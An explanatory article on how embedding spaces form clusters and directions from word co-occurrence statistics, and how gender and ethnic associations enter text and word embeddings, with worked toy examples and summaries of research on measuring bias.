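# Bias and Semantic Clustering in Embedding Spaces

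## What an embedding is and what bias means here

An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word, a text or an image. Programs learn these lists from large collections of data, so that items with similar meanings receive similar numbers. Search engines, recommendation feeds, recruiting software and chatbots rely on embeddings because a computer can compare two lists of numbers much faster than it can compare two documents. The same process also places groups of people near certain occupations, traits and judgements. Research on bias in embedding spaces examines how that happens, how to measure it, and whether systems that search, rank or classify by the distance between embeddings treat people unequally as a result.

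### Vectors, neighbours and directions

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space or as an arrow from the origin to that point. Psychologists described words this way long before the work was automated. In 1957 Charles Osgood and colleagues found that the emotional meaning of words varied along three scales: pleasantness, intensity and degree of control. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give "heartbreak" as (2.5, 5.7, 3.6) on such scales and "courageous" as (8.0, 5.5, 7.4). In modern embeddings, a program derives the numbers from the contexts in which words occur instead of from human ratings. A word typically gets between 50 and 1,000 numbers, and no single number has a clear interpretation. The vectors' positions relative to one another carry the meaning. The embedding space is the set of all the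 vectors, with the distances and directions between them.

The usual gauge of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To compute it, one multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the products, which gives the dot product, and then divides by the lengths of both vectors:

cosine(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in a. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. The formula divides by the vectors' lengths because the raw dot product tends to be larger for long vectors. In the simplest embeddings, which count neighbouring words, common words have long vectors and would otherwise score high just for being common.

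A toy space with two numbers per word keeps the arithmetic short. Nobody trained these vectors, and they are no evidence about real language.

| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| he | 1 | 0 |
| she | −1 | 0 |
| nurse | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| receptionist | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| captain | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| engineer | 0.8 | −0.6 |

Every vector in the table has length 1 (for nurse, 0.36 + 0.64 = 1), so the cosine of the angle between two vectors is their dot product. For nurse and receptionist, the cosine is (−0.6 × −0.8) + (0.8 × 0.6) = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Ranking vectors of length 1 by angle gives the same order as ranking them by straight-line distance, because the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine.

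A word's nearest neighbours are the words whose embeddings have the highest cosine with its own. In one set of embeddings that Jurafsky and Martin describe, the neighbours of "frog" include "frogs", "toad", "lizard" and several Latin names of frog groups. Embeddings can also register a relation between things that share almost no features but belong to the same everyday event, such as coffee and a cup, or a surgeon and a scalpel. This is how a word for a group of people can come to lie near a word for a job.

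A cluster is a group of vectors that lie closer to one another than to the rest. In the toy space, the occupations form two clusters, nurse with receptionist and captain with engineer. K-means, a common method for finding clusters automatically, places a chosen number k of centre points in the space, assigns every vector to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its vectors. It repeats the last two steps until no vector changes centre. With two centres that start at nurse and captain, k-means finds the two occupational clusters immediately. If the centres start at nurse and receptionist instead, it stops at a poor grouping that pairs nurse with engineer, so analysts usually run it from several starting points.

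Subtracting one vector from another gives a direction. In the toy space, he − she is (2, 0), and dividing by its length gives (1, 0), the gender direction. A word's projection is its position along this direction. Because the direction has length 1, the projection is the dot product of the word's vector and the direction. Nurse projects to −0.6, on the side of "she", and engineer to 0.8, on the side of "he". The second number in each vector stands for everything else that sets the words apart. It is zero for "he" and "she" but differs sharply between the two occupational clusters, so the clusters differ in more than gender. Trained spaces also contain such directions. In word2vec and GloVe, two widely used sets of word vectors, king − man + woman is close to queen.

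### Words, whole texts and images

Word2vec and GloVe are static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence, so "mouse" the rodent and "mouse" the computer device share the same vector. Linguists build a separate embedding space for each decade of text to trace how meanings shift, and developers have long fed static embeddings into larger language systems. Static embeddings are also simple to inspect, which helps explain why so much of the research on bias starts from them.

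A text embedding model represents a whole sentence or document as one vector. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard construction. A language model produces a vector for each word in its context, a pooling step merges these into one vector, and further training moves the vectors of related texts, such as a question and its answer, closer together. The pooling step can be a simple average, as it is in Google's Gemini Embedding 2. That model outputs 3,072 numbers per item, with shorter versions of 1,536 and 768, according to *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026).

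Joint image-text models put pictures and words into one space, so a written query can retrieve a photograph. Older models such as CLIP use a separate encoder for each medium, trained on matched pairs of images and captions. Gemini Embedding 2 instead passes text, images, audio and video through a single model. In November 2026, the French company Mistral released a small open-weight model for images, video and multilingual text, which it recommends for search, classification and dataset curation.

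Search is the most direct use of embeddings. In dense retrieval, a system embeds all its documents in advance, embeds each query as it arrives, and returns the documents whose vectors are nearest to the query's. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn*, a 2026 paper on job and people search, calls embeddings built on large language models the dominant approach to retrieval at scale.

*Efficient GPU Retrieval for Semantic Search* (Das, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a LinkedIn system that searches hundreds of millions of profiles for requests such as "a fintech founder in Berlin who worked in payments". The system scores eight segments of each embedding separately, rather than relying on one overall cosine similarity, and combines the scores so that a profile must satisfy every non-negotiable part of the request.

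Retrieval is normally only the first stage. It produces a shortlist, which a slower model, called a reranker, then puts in order. *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026) presents embedding models together with rerankers for these two stages. A reranker can move a badly placed document up only if the document made the shortlist.

In a recommendation feed, the person takes the place of the query. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025) describes a system that embeds members and posts with the same language model, then fetches the posts with the highest cosine similarity to each member. Job candidate screening works similarly. *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (2026) describes a design in which software embeds every candidate profile once, embeds each new job order when it arrives, and finds the nearest profiles among possibly millions.

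Chatbots that use retrieval-augmented generation rely on embeddings in a step their users rarely see. A search system finds passages whose embeddings are close to that of the user's question and passes them to the language model, which uses them to write its answer. The model doesn't receive passages that the search ranks too low. Zhang and colleagues count embedding-based search among the key components of such systems.

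### Association, stereotype and unequal outcome

Researchers have used "bias" to mean quite different things. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language systems and found the label "racial bias" applied to at least three phenomena: embeddings in which African-American names lie nearer to unpleasant words, sentiment software whose scores change with the name in a sentence, and toxicity detectors that rate tweets in African-American English as more offensive. The first is a property of vectors, while the other two are behaviors of finished systems. It helps to distinguish between an association, a stereotype and an unequal outcome.

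An association is a statistical regularity in the vectors in which one set of words lies closer to certain other words than a comparison set does. Scores computed from the vectors alone, such as the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), are intrinsic measures and can detect only associations. Many associations are harmless. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, found that words for flowers lie closer to pleasant words than words for insects do, and recovered accurate information about the share of women in various occupations. They use "bias" in the machine-learning sense of prior information, which any learning system needs.

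Here, a stereotype is an association that people would reject as a generalisation about a group, so calculations on the vectors alone can't identify one. In the toy space, the cosine between "she" and "nurse" would be 0.6 whether it reflected the proportion of women in nursing or a belief that men make poor nurses. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues make a similar distinction with the word "prejudice", which they reserve for harmful biases. They hold that only its consequences identify prejudice, and conclude that no purely algorithmic method can eliminate it. That conclusion follows from their definition more than from their experiments, but the definition seems reasonable.

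An unequal outcome is a difference in what a system does to people. For example, a hiring classifier might reject a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men, or a moderation tool might penalise posts in African-American English more often than others. Measures of such differences are called extrinsic. Blodgett and colleagues call it allocational harm when a system distributes jobs, credit or other opportunities unfairly, and representational harm when it demeans a group, portrays it less favourably than others or ignores it. Talat and Blodgett (2025), in *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing*, add quality-of-service harm, where a product works less well for some groups. Representational harm makes the three senses of bias harder to rank, because a search page full of stereotypes can wrong people even if nobody loses a job over it.

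An association is not necessarily a stereotype, as the example of flowers and insects shows. A stereotype in the vectors also doesn't necessarily lead to an unequal outcome, because it may shift scores too little to change the order of a shortlist, or the system may never compare the words involved. Outcomes can also be unequal when the vectors contain no stereotype about a group. *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* warns that general-purpose models can misplace job descriptions and résumés whose vocabulary differs from their training text. If one group of applicants uses such vocabulary more often, its members could rank lower.

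Experiments support this caution, but the results are mixed. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, compared the two kinds of measure across hundreds of trained models and found no reliable correlation that held across tasks and languages. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two measures had mostly been applied to different biases. With matched word lists, they found moderate to high correlations in some settings and little or none in others. An association score can therefore be a useful warning, but someone still has to check the system itself.

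Early papers rarely made that check. Of the 146 papers that Blodgett and colleagues surveyed, 30 gave allocational harm as a motivation, and only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to cite effects on later systems, such as résumé filters, without measuring them.

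## How word statistics become clusters and directions

A program that makes embeddings starts from plain text, with no list of synonyms, genders or occupations, and can use only which words occur near which others. The linguist J. R. Firth held in 1957 that a word's meaning is defined by "the company it keeps". According to *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018), all the standard methods are based on this idea. For the simplest embeddings, researchers can now calculate the vectors almost exactly from the word counts, so they can explain why particular clusters and directions appear.

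### Counting companions

First, a program counts co-occurrences by recording which other words appear within a few positions of each word in a text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, did this for the 25,000 most frequent words of English Wikipedia. They counted neighbours up to 16 words to either side and gave closer ones more weight. Dividing the count for a pair of words i and j by the total gives P_ij, the probability that a random pair of neighbours consists of those two words. P_i is the overall probability of word i.

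Raw counts mostly reflect how common a word is, since "the" occurs near everything. The second step is therefore to compare each count with chance. If words fell at random, i and j would co-occur with probability P_i × P_j. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio between the actual and the chance probability:

PMI(i, j) = log( P_ij / (P_i × P_j) )

It is zero when a pair co-occurs exactly as often as chance predicts, positive when the pair co-occurs more often than that, and negative when the pair co-occurs less often.

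The invented counts below cover 1,600 pairs of neighbouring words. The four words are equally common, so we would expect 100 pairs in each cell by chance. The diagonal cells show how often a word appears near another occurrence of itself.

| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 180 | 120 | 60 | 40 |
| queen | 120 | 180 | 40 | 60 |
| man | 60 | 40 | 180 | 120 |
| woman | 40 | 60 | 120 | 180 |

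The PMI of "king" and "queen" is log(120/100), or 0.18. For "king" and "woman" it is log(40/100), or −0.92.

### From counts to vectors

Word2vec goes through the text pair by pair, without writing out this table, and adjusts the vectors to reduce a penalty that depends on the dot product x of the two words' vectors. The penalty is log(1 + e^−x) for a pair that occurs together in the text and log(1 + e^x) for a pair drawn at random. A dot product of 2 gives a penalty of 0.13 for a pair that occurs together and 2.13 for a random pair, so training pushes the vectors of words that occur together towards each other and those of random pairs apart.

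These two pressures balance at a definite point. Over the whole text, the penalty for words i and j is proportional to

P_ij × log(1 + e^−x) + P_i × P_j × log(1 + e^x)

and it is lowest where e^x equals P_ij / (P_i × P_j), which means where x equals the PMI. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg pointed this out in 2014. With enough numbers per word, word2vec's dot products would simply reproduce the PMI table.

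In practice there are far too few numbers. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has a table of 100 million cells, while 200 numbers per word make only 2 million. The vectors have to compress the table, and it was unclear which compression word2vec arrives at. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answered this for a close relative of word2vec. They replaced both penalties with polynomials that are accurate for small dot products. The balance point then moves from the PMI to a slightly different quantity, which they call M*:

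M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i × P_j) / ( ½ (P_ij + P_i × P_j) )

M* is the actual co-occurrence probability minus the chance probability, divided by the average of the two. For "king" and "queen" it is 20/110, or 0.18, and for "king" and "woman" it is −60/70, or −0.86. M* is close to the PMI for pairs that co-occur about as often as chance predicts, but always lies between −2 and 2. The PMI of a pair that never co-occurs is minus infinity, and compressing the PMI table directly wastes most of the capacity on such pairs.

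The best compression of M* uses its eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern of numbers, one per word, that only changes by a scale factor when multiplied by M*. The scale factor is the eigenvalue. In the toy table, the row of M* for "king" is (0.57, 0.18, −0.50, −0.86). Multiplying each number by the matching entry in the pattern (½, ½, −½, −½) and adding the products gives 1.06, which is 2.11 times the pattern's entry for "king". The other three rows give the same factor, so 2.11 is the eigenvalue. The pattern (½, −½, ½, −½) has an eigenvalue of 0.75, and the remaining two patterns have −0.60 and 0.03. A pattern with a large eigenvalue accounts for much of the table.

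The embeddings follow from a short formula:

W = Φ √|Λ|

Φ contains the patterns, one per column, and Λ their eigenvalues. To get a word's coordinate, one takes its entry in a pattern and multiplies it by the square root of the eigenvalue's size. The formula ignores the eigenvalue's sign because word2vec trains two vectors per word, one for its role as the centre word and one for its role as a neighbour, and the two can differ in sign. With two numbers per word, the toy table gives:

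| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| king | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| queen | 0.73 | −0.43 |
| man | −0.73 | 0.43 |
| woman | −0.73 | −0.43 |

The first number separates royalty from commoners and the second separates the genders, although nobody labelled either property.

According to the theorem in the 2025 paper, the best vectors with d numbers per word come from the top d eigenvectors of M*, if training weights the word pairs in a particular way. Word2vec's usual settings only approximate that weighting, so Karkada and colleagues tested the result on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 numbers per word. Word2vec solved 68.0% of a standard set of analogies, compared with 66.3% for vectors calculated directly from M*. Vectors from the PMI table solved only 8.4%, or 50.6% with the negative entries set to zero.

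They also derive the order in which a model learns these patterns. When training starts from very small random vectors, the model learns the patterns one after another, beginning with those that have the largest eigenvalues. The derivation is not yet fully rigorous, but they expect it can be made so. On Wikipedia, the first three patterns correspond to biography, government and geography. By about the hundredth pattern, the top words no longer have anything obvious in common.

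### Clusters, parallel lines, circles and trees

Clusters follow from the definition of an eigenvector. A word's entry in a pattern equals the dot product of its row of M* with the pattern, divided by the eigenvalue. Two words with identical rows therefore get identical vectors, and words with similar rows get similar ones, at least along the patterns with large eigenvalues. Words can be neighbours without occurring together. For example, "nurse" and "receptionist" can be neighbours because both occur near "appointment" and "patient".

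The same rule places an occupation along a gender direction. Suppose the toy text also contains "nurse", 10% more often than chance near "queen" and "woman" and 10% less often near "king" and "man". Using the existing patterns, its coordinates come to about 0 for royalty and −0.23 for gender, roughly halfway to "woman". (Strictly, a fifth word would also change the patterns a little.)

A shared direction, such as the one from "queen" to "king" and from "woman" to "man", needs a further explanation. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) treat each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and feminine or not. They assume that each attribute independently affects which words a word appears with, so the ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence is a product with one factor per attribute. In the toy table, two words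 get a factor of 1.5 if they share royal status and 0.5 if they differ, and a factor of 1.2 if they share gender and 0.8 if they differ. "King" and "queen" share royal status but differ in gender, so they co-occur 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as often as chance.

The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so each attribute adds a separate term to the PMI and a separate shift to the vector. Changing "feminine" to "masculine" moves every word's vector by the same amount, whatever the word's other attributes, which is why king − man + woman lands on queen. This holds exactly in the model. Analogies still worked very well when Korchinski and colleagues added noise to a version with 12 attributes and kept only 15% of the possible words, which discards more than 97% of the table.

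Real gender directions are less tidy. In the 2025 experiments on Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that the difference vectors of related word pairs consist of a common signal plus what looks like random noise. A few of the top patterns together supply most of the signal, but no single pattern matches it closely. Adding dimensions to the vectors first captures more of the signal, then mostly adds noise.

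Analogy scores somewhat overstate how regular the geometry is. The standard test excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers, and earlier studies found that a plain nearest-neighbour search performs competitively in several categories. A correct answer is therefore consistent with the lines between paired words being parallel, but doesn't establish that they are.

Concepts that vary continuously produce curves. Two months co-occur more often the closer they are in the calendar, and the frequency depends almost entirely on the interval between them, so January and March co-occur about as often as June and August. The table for such words looks the same whichever month it starts from, and Karkada and colleagues proved in the 2026 paper that the patterns of such a table are waves. The two patterns with the largest eigenvalues are a sine and a cosine that complete one cycle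 per year, and plotting one against the other gives a circle with the months in order. Faster waves have smaller eigenvalues and add ripples.

Historical years have a beginning and an end, so they form an open curve instead of a loop. In Wikipedia data, the curve has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss those years. Because the waves vary smoothly with time, a simple linear formula can recover the year from its vector. The vectors for US state names form a distorted map of the country.

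Concepts that divide into kinds and sub-kinds form a tree. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, used WordNet, a dictionary database that files each noun under a more general one, such as "owl" under "bird" and "bird" under "animal". They found that words co-occur less, on average, the more steps separate them in this tree. They proved that if co-occurrence depended only on the number of steps, the patterns would split the tree from coarse to fine. For a small tree of organisms, the first pattern is roughly the same for all words, the second separates animals from plants, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

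They then sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words for each suitable starting word. The patterns in the word2vec vectors matched the prediction much more closely than they did when the labels were shuffled, but far from perfectly. The theory ignores how individual word pairs deviate from the average.

### What remains after the direct evidence is gone

Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, tested whether an embedding relates "king" to "queen" because of sentences that mention both. Their corpus was about 106 million sentences of web text. For each relation, such as a country and its capital, they removed every sentence that contained a matching pair, then trained word2vec again from scratch. In a stricter version, they removed every sentence that contained any two words from the relation's whole word list, so "king"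 no longer appeared with "woman" or "father" either. Because deletion also makes the words rarer, they ran further versions with replacement sentences, each containing only one of the words.

The table gives the percentage of analogies that the retrained vectors solved.

| Relation | Full text | Matching pairs removed | Any two words removed | Any two removed, with replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
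| Family (king, queen) | 91.1 | 85.0 | 69.8 | 72.9 |
| Male and female (son, daughter) | 48.0 | 42.8 | 38.6 | 40.0 |
| Capitals of the world | 49.4 | 31.3 | 30.1 | 33.6 |
| Famous name and occupation | 45.1 | 41.8 | 12.0 | 34.9 |
| Average, Google test set | 51.9 | 43.7 | 41.2 | 42.7 |
| Average, BATS test set | 18.3 | 16.2 | 13.3 | 16.0 |

Most of the ability survives, but world capitals lost more than a third of their score as soon as the matching pairs were removed. In the harsh version, the score for names and occupations collapsed mostly because of rarity, since replacement sentences brought it back to 34.9%. Replacements helped little for family words, which suggests that sentences mentioning two relatives contribute something beyond word frequency.

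These results seem to conflict with one earlier explanation. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* proves that an analogy holds exactly only if, among other conditions, a score based on how often the two words of a pair co-occur is the same for every pair. But the proof assumes that the vectors reproduce the whole co-occurrence table. Vectors with a few hundred numbers don't, and analogies evidently still work in them without the sentences that contain both words of a pair.

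Two later experiments edited the table of statistics instead of the text. Korchinski and colleagues set the entries for matching pairs to zero in a table from Wikipedia and saw little loss in analogy scores. Karkada and colleagues set the 144 month-to-month entries to the value that chance predicts, according to the appendix of their 2026 paper, although its abstract describes removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. With 1,000 numbers per word, the months still formed a circle in the right order. (The plot's axes leave out "May", which is also a verb.) Deleting those sentences would be a somewhat harder test, because it would also remove the other words in them.

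The explanation is that the time of year affects many words besides the names of the months. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues model this with a hidden variable t, the date, which no word states directly. Each word i has a peak season t_i, and its probability rises near that date:

P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − t_i))

Here g is a curve that peaks at zero and averages zero over the year. If words are otherwise independent, the co-occurrence of any two words, averaged over all dates, depends only on the gap between their seasons. "December" and "January" then get similar vectors because both often appear near "ski" and "snow", whether or not they appear near each other.

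The deletion matters less as the vocabulary grows, because the eigenvalues of the seasonal patterns grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the number of deleted entries stays at 144 (out of 625 million). In the limit of a very large vocabulary, the deletion has no effect on the top patterns. Korchinski and colleagues make a similar argument for analogies. With n words, removing all the matching pairs changes the table by an amount of order √n, while the eigenvalues are of order n.

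A further test supports this account. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not.

Even the toy table shows the effect. If the counts for king–queen and man–woman go back to 100, the royalty and gender patterns remain the top two, with eigenvalues of 1.93 and 0.93, and the analogy still works. "King" still appears more often with "man" than with "woman", which is enough to place it on the masculine side. The toy table is unusually symmetrical, so it shows the mechanism but not its strength in real text.

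The same mechanism probably applies to social bias. If gender or race influences the statistics of many words, such as first names, clothes, hobbies and places, then deleting every sentence that links a group to an occupation would probably leave much of the association intact. This is an inference from the mechanism, not a tested result. The family and male–female pairs in the experiment by Chiang and colleagues are gendered by definition, and neither that experiment nor the two later ones tested a stereotype such as "she" and "nurse", or any association with race. The inference would also fail for an attribute that few other words share. A related redundancy may help explain why removing a gender direction from finished vectors leaves traces of gender.

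### Whole texts and large language models

Large language models train on a different task, predicting the next word from the words before it, but their final step resembles word2vec. The model turns the preceding text into a vector and scores each possible next word by the dot product of that vector with the word's own vector.

*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) describes the table behind this task, which has a row for each word and a column for each context. Each cell starts as 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training text and 0 otherwise, and then the column's average is subtracted. The vectors again come from the table's dominant patterns. Words that follow the same contexts end up close together, as do contexts followed by similar words.

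Broad distinctions also came first in a small language model that Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained on sentences about organisms. The categories of animals and plants emerged within 20 passes through the data, while finer ones, such as living in water, took between 40 and 200. They also ran k-means on the top patterns from a set of children's stories, and the 32 resulting clusters included one of past-tense verbs and another of proper names. Single patterns mostly had no clear meaning, but combinations of several had one, including in GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI.

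The theory assumes that each vector has at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has words, but real models have far fewer. Google's Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from 2024, has 2,304 numbers per vector and a vocabulary of 256,000 word pieces. The result on the order of learning also relies on a simpler penalty than developers normally use.

The further training of a text embedding model is usually contrastive. It pulls together positive pairs, such as a question and its answer, and pushes apart negative pairs, such as the same question and an unrelated passage. Word2vec does the same with single words, where a positive pair is two words that occur near each other.

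Karkada and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that their first step also works for penalties of this general form. The same approximation yields a target table whose entries depend on how often two items form a positive pair compared with a negative one. They work this out for SimCLR, a contrastive method for images. The choice of pairs therefore shapes the target as co-occurrence does for words. If the positive pairs in a job-matching dataset link certain résumés to certain jobs, the target reflects those links. The second step, an exact formula for the trained vectors, may be hard to obtain when the inputs are whole texts. Texts also share words and phrases, so an adjustment for one text changes the vectors of many others.

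For large models, the evidence comes mainly from comparing shapes. Karkada and colleagues found the circle of months and the curve of years inside Gemma 2 2B. They also compared the map of US states with EmbeddingGemma, a text embedding model with 308 million parameters, and judged by eye, the broadest patterns agreed well. Nava and Wyart found tree-like splitting in the word vectors that Gemma 2B uses for its predictions, and the match was clearly better than with shuffled labels.

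Word counts don't explain some differences between Gemma and static embeddings. Gemma splits years into separate digits, which gives 1735 and 1835 similar representations. It can also use context. On its own, "May" lies off the circle of months, as it does in static embeddings, but after the words "The month of the year is" it moves onto it. A theory built on one vector per word doesn't explain this shift, and neither group claims to explain how models like Gemma train.

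The agreement makes co-occurrence a good first explanation for broad, stable patterns in large models. It is weaker evidence for claims about how a current embedding model represents a particular sentence, such as one about a nurse, because the vector depends on the whole sentence and on training pairs that developers often don't publish.

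## How social associations enter the vectors

"Nurse" falls on the feminine side of an embedding space when it occurs near feminine words more often than chance predicts. This pattern can reflect who does the job, whom writers choose to write about, what roles they give those people, and what they leave out because readers will assume it. The word counts combine these causes, so we can't tell from the vector alone how much each contributed.

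### Who appears in text, and in which roles

English text mentions men more often than women. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, note that "he" outnumbers "she" in news coverage and published books, possibly in part because writers use "he" for a person of unknown gender. That difference alone shouldn't associate occupations with men, because pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how common each word is. If "he" were twice as common as "she" near every word, both would have the same PMI with "engineer". An association arises only if "he" is overrepresented near some words and "she" near others.

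Stories supply many of these associations. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *The Cinderella Complex*, analysed 7,226 books, 6,087 film synopses and 1,109 film scripts. They found that the words around male characters tended to be about adventure, while female characters depended on men for their happiness. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* applied association tests to vectors from 82 language editions of Wikipedia and found stronger gender stereotypes in more economically developed and individualistic countries.

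Some of the uneven co-occurrence between job titles and gendered words is accidental, because the gendered word refers to someone else. *Sexist textbooks*, an analysis of 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries, counted how often job titles share a sentence with gendered words. By that count, "he went to the doctor" links doctors with men, although "he" is the patient. Word2vec also learns from nearby words, so the gender of patients, clients and pupils can affect the vectors for the occupations that serve them.

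### The default and the marked group

Linguists call a phrase marked when it adds an element to the plain form. "Female engineer," for example, is marked for gender. Readers may still picture a man when they read "engineer" alone, which makes men the default. *Marked Personas* (2023), which presents a method for finding stereotypes in language model output, takes men and white people as the defaults in English web text.

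Bailey and colleagues studied vectors trained on 630 billion words from the web. They found that thirty words for people in general, such as "person" and "humanity", lay closer to words for men than to words for women, by about half a standard deviation. Words for women also lay closer to stereotypically feminine traits, such as "compassionate", than to stereotypically masculine ones, such as "brave", while words for men lay about equally close to both.

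Treating one group as the default can change what a system infers. *Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2021) describes a model, built on GloVe vectors, that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Given "A person prepared a meal", the model assigned a 93% probability that "He prepared a meal" follows and a 24% probability that "She prepared a meal" follows, although neither does. For race, *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) reports that white is the default in CLIP.

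Naming a group in a text also moves the text's vector. In the toy space, "engineer" is (0.8, −0.6). Suppose that "male" and "female" have the same vectors as "he" and "she", (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and that a text's vector is the average of its words' vectors.

| Text | Vector | Cosine with "engineer" |
|---|---|---|
| engineer | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.00 |
| male engineer | (0.9, −0.3) | 0.95 |
| female engineer | (−0.1, −0.3) | 0.32 |

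The gap between the last two rows comes from the masculine lean of "engineer". But adding a gendered word would move a text even without that lean. If "engineer" were at (0, −1), both two-word phrases would have a cosine of 0.71 with it. If writers added "female" for women and nothing for men, only the texts about women would move away from a search for "engineer". The effect is smaller in longer texts. With four words at the original position of "engineer" and one gendered word, the cosines are 0.99 for "male" and 0.98 for "female". Real text embedding models process words in context, so these numbers show only the direction of the effect.

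In *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024) found little evidence that writers mention a worker's gender because it is surprising, as people mention a banana's colour when it is blue but rarely when it is yellow. They counted how often adjectives such as "male" or "female" modified 37 job titles in 119 billion words from Reddit and 3 billion from Wikipedia. If surprise were the reason, writers should mention gender most often for jobs dominated by either sex. The correlation between gender mentions and dominance by one sex was only 0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 on Wikipedia.

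On Reddit, mentions of gender, both "male" and "female", instead rose with the share of women in the job, with a correlation of about 0.5. Wikipedia showed little of this. The Reddit result fits the lopsided traits that Bailey and colleagues found, since in both cases gender is tied more to women than to men. It also weakens the usual explanation of "female engineer", because although men may well be the default engineers, writers on Reddit mention gender more around nurses. Most of the comments on woman-dominated jobs that Ju and colleagues read were derogatory or sexually explicit, and those words count as neighbours too.

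### A century of American text

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, compared vectors with the US census. They used word2vec vectors from Google News for the recent picture, and nine sets of vectors, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, for the history. For each set, they averaged the vectors of words for women and did the same for men. An occupation w then gets the score

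score(w) = |w − men| − |w − women|

where the bars denote straight-line distance. A positive score means that the occupation lies closer to the words for women.

In the Google News vectors, the scores rose with women's share of each occupation in the census, which accounted for about half of the variation in the scores (r² = 0.499). Occupations with equal numbers of men and women scored close to zero. The historical vectors were noisier, with an r² as low as 0.123 in one decade, and in every decade the evenly split occupations lay closer to the words for men. A given score corresponded to roughly the same share of women in every decade, so the scores can be compared over time.

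From the 1950s to the 1990s, occupation words became, on average, more associated with women as women took more of these jobs. The associations of adjectives changed most between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement. Words for competence, such as "logical", slowly became more associated with women after 1960, while words for appearance showed no significant trend. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 but was no longer in the top hundred by 1990.

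Garg and colleagues used surnames to measure ethnic associations. The adjectives closest to Asian surnames included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel" in 1910, and "passive", "inhibited" and "sensitive" in 1990. Ethnic associations with occupations matched employment data less closely than gender associations did, with an r² of 0.279 for Hispanic names and 0.065 for Asian ones. The study has no results for Black Americans because their surnames overlap too much with those of white Americans.

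Garg and colleagues also tested whether the vectors reflect more than labour statistics. They used crowd workers' ratings of how strongly people stereotype each occupation as male or female. From both these ratings and the vector scores, they subtracted the values predicted from census data. The two sets of remainders had a correlation of 0.811. This is strong evidence that the vectors also carry stereotypes that employment figures don't explain, although the raters may not represent the US population.

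### Where text embedding models agree

In *Bias in Text Embedding Models*, Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison on nine commercial and open models. They measured whether each of almost 60 occupations lay closer to "woman" or "man", and to "girl" or "boy". The table lists the occupations at or near the extremes.

| Model | Towards "woman" and "girl" | Towards "man" and "boy" |
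|---|---|---|
| AI21 | nurse, nanny, housekeeper | captain, maestro, mechanic |
| Amazon Titan | secretary, hairdresser, nurse | maestro, manager, captain |
| BAAI | sheriff, hairdresser, nurse | boss, CEO, manager |
| Cohere | homemaker, nurse, housekeeper | captain, manager, skipper |
| Google BERT-large | broadcaster, interior designer, bookkeeper | protégé, mechanic, tailor |
| Meta Llama 2 70B | guidance counselor, construction worker, supervisor | none |
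| OpenAI ada-002 | homemaker, socialite, nurse | manager |
| TU Darmstadt | housekeeper, nurse, socialite | philosopher, janitor, magician |
| Voyage AI | socialite, secretary, nanny | mechanic, chief, skipper |

Words for care and housework recur on the feminine side, and words for command on the masculine side. "Nurse" appears in six of the nine rows. Differences between the models partly explain the odd results. BERT and Llama 2 are general language models without the further training that makes a text embedding model, and the BAAI model that placed "sheriff" on the feminine side is a Chinese-language version tested on English words. But neither explanation applies to OpenAI's model, which placed "CEO" on the feminine side, against the general pattern.

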